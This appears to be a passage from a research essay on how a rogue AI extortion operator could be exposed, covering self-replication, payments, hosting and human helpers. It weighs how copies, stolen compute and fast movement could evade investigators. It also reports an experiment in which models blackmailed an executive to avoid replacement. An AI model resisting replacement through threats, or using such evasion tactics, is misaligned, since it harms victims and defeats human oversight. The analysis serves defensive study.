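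In one respect, an AI would be easier to stop than a human operator. American police knew who Matveev was but couldn't arrest him in Russia. They wouldn't need an extradition treaty to switch off an AI on a server in Frankfurt. A government that shields criminals from arrest would offer an AI less protection, unless it also protected the AI's servers.

In another respect, an AI is harder to deal with than a person, because it can run as many copies. If investigators have a 90% chance of finding and removing each copy, and the copies are independent, the chance of removing all of them is only 35% for ten copies and about 0.003% for 100. Air and colleagues conclude that there is no single off switch for such a population.

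However, the copies may not be independent. They might all pay from one wallet or rent from one host, and an AI that relies on a commercial model depends on one company no matter how many copies of its software are running. Investigators would then do better looking for what the copies share than chasing them one at a time. Copies that share nothing are safer, but each has to pay its own costs, so together they make more outside contacts.

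There is usually still somebody to arrest, because people direct the agents, as in the JADEPUFFER and Aur0ra attacks. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that AI agents have already broken into systems and broken out of systems meant to contain them, but considers a full escape hypothetical. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

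### Four AI operators

An AI that extorts money to buy computing power still has to reach its victim, receive the payment and rent a machine. If the host accepts bitcoin, the AI can pay it directly from the ransom without using an exchange, but the blockchain would then connect the victim's payment to the company that runs the AI's server. A human can survive losing the bank account or car that his ransom money leads to. If the AI goes through an exchange first, a second company has records of the transaction. The error explanation predicts that an AI that made no mistakes would keep running indefinitely, while the contact explanation predicts that it would still sometimes lose money or servers, often on the same day that a supplier's other customers lose theirs.

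An AI that ran on stolen computing power and never spent its ransoms would have far fewer contacts. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a program that spreads through a network and reasons on the machines it has infected. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study by Zhou and Freeman (2026), found that a small model could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. In October, Zhou and Freeman expected that small models would be able to manage the whole process in simplified tests by the end of 2026, and might spread this way soon after. Their forecast included cheap household devices such as television boxes.

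This AI has no customer account and no bills, but it still has to use the processors and network connections of machines whose owners never agreed to host it. Air and colleagues list signs an owner might notice, including very large file transfers and unusual activity on the machine's chips. The contact explanation therefore predicts that owners will keep finding individual copies, even perfectly careful ones, while the error explanation predicts that they'll find only copies that did something avoidable. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect the whole operation to end. The case is slightly odd, because an AI that never spends a ransom has little reason to demand one.

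Under either explanation, an AI is easiest to expose if it pays human helpers. It has to recruit, instruct and pay people who might collect money for it, answer a telephone or lend it a name, and each of them keeps messages and payment records. Helpers also get tired, tell their partners about the work and use their own email addresses. The error explanation predicts that a helper's slip will expose the AI, while the contact explanation predicts that helpers who do everything right will also expose it, for example because one of them is an undercover officer. A helper who has never met his employer can't name it and may not know that it's an AI, but he can show police where the money came from.

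*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes blockchain systems in which AI agents trade, and suggests spending rules that would let an agent buy computing power but not human labour. Such a rule could leave an agent without human helpers, but only if someone other than the agent controls its wallet.

An AI may also demand a concession instead of money. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment called *Agentic Misalignment*, models had access to the email of an invented company that planned to replace them. Several threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled the replacement. There was no payment to trace or freeze, but the blackmail still required a message to the victim, a computer to run the model, and some way of finding out whether the victim had complied.

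An AI's demand can reveal which system sent it. Nearly everyone wants money, so a ransom demand does little to identify its sender, but few would benefit from the survival of one particular AI system. In the experiment, the executive would have known at once which system was threatening him and where to switch it off. A concession is also easy to withdraw, unlike a bitcoin payment, so the AI would have to maintain its threat and keep checking that the concession still held. The contact explanation predicts that investigators would find such an AI through its demand, its messages or its server, and never through a payment. The error explanation predicts that they would not find it as long as it avoided careless disclosures. But it is hard to call a revealing demand careless if the AI made the threat in order to get what it demanded.

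### Three objections

#### An AI could make very few contacts

If an AI extorted one victim and paid for one machine, it might have 20 contacts in its first year. With a risk per contact (r) of 0.002, its total risk of exposure that year would be about 4%. This objection largely succeeds. The contact explanation gives no strong reason to expect police to find a patient, small-scale operator, whether human or AI.

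But the AI can't stop transacting. Over 20 years it would make 240 monthly payments to a host, and at the same risk per payment, r, these would carry a total risk of 38% if they were independent. Payments to a single host aren't independent, and most of the risk then depends on whether anyone ever examines that host's records. Cheap machines run only small models, so an AI that needs a more capable model has to earn more and therefore deal with more people.

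#### An AI could move faster than anyone examines the records

In experiments by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. They compare this with a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant, which found that companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder. An AI that moved to a new machine every hour could be 240 machines away by then.

Speed helps most when the AI can abandon whatever the records lead to. It can leave a server behind in an hour, but moving money adds another entry to the blockchain. Investigators can read that entry years later, as they did with UNKN's wallet, and it remains useful if the AI still has the money or something it bought. Defenders can also use programs to suspend an account or block a transfer within seconds, without waiting for a person to notice.

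The supply of machines also limits how fast an AI could copy itself. If every copy made another each hour, there would be over a million within 20 hours, probably far more than the vulnerable servers with suitable chips could run. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle. Household devices are much more plentiful, but Zhou and Freeman expect copies on them to double only every few days. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would become about ten in ten days.

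#### Tiny risks would add up over an enormous number of contacts

The opposite objection is that an AI would be *more* exposed than a human, because it can negotiate with hundreds of victims at once. Even if r were 0.00002, a hundredth of the earlier figure, 100,000 independent contacts would carry an 86% risk of at least one exposure.

The arithmetic supports the contact explanation, but an exposed AI might lose only one account or one copy, whereas a human who makes 100,000 contacts risks his freedom at each of them. An AI with many separate copies could be exposed every week and keep operating, as ransomware groups do when they lose a server. Its survival depends on replacing accounts and machines as fast as it loses them. It has to buy or steal the replacements, and both require new contacts. No one has measured an AI operator's rates of loss and replacement.

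### What would settle the question?

A flawless AI operator would be hard to recognise even if one existed, because outsiders can't see the errors it avoided. Comparing AI operators that differ in how careful they are or how many contacts they make is more practical. The comparisons should cover places where police are equally able and willing to act. Otherwise, a difference between two operators may only show that one rents its servers from a better-protected host.

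| What to look at | Would favour the error explanation | Would favour the contact explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per 1,000 contacts as AI agents become more careful | They keep falling towards zero | They fall at first, then level off |
| The first lead in each case | Usually something avoidable, such as an open folder | Usually something the extortion required, such as a payment or a hosting account |
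| Equally careful operators with different numbers of contacts | They are exposed about equally often | Those with more contacts are exposed more often |
| Police obtain a supplier's records | Mainly careless customers lose money or servers | Careful customers lose them almost as often |
| Hosting firms introduce stricter identity checks | Careful operators are exposed no more often than before | Careful operators lose more accounts, or turn to stolen machines |
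| AI operators that use human helpers | Exposure usually follows a helper's slip | Exposure is common even when the helpers were careful |
| AI operators that demand concessions, not money | Careful ones are exposed no less often than careful ones that take ransoms | Careful ones lose servers but are never found through a payment |
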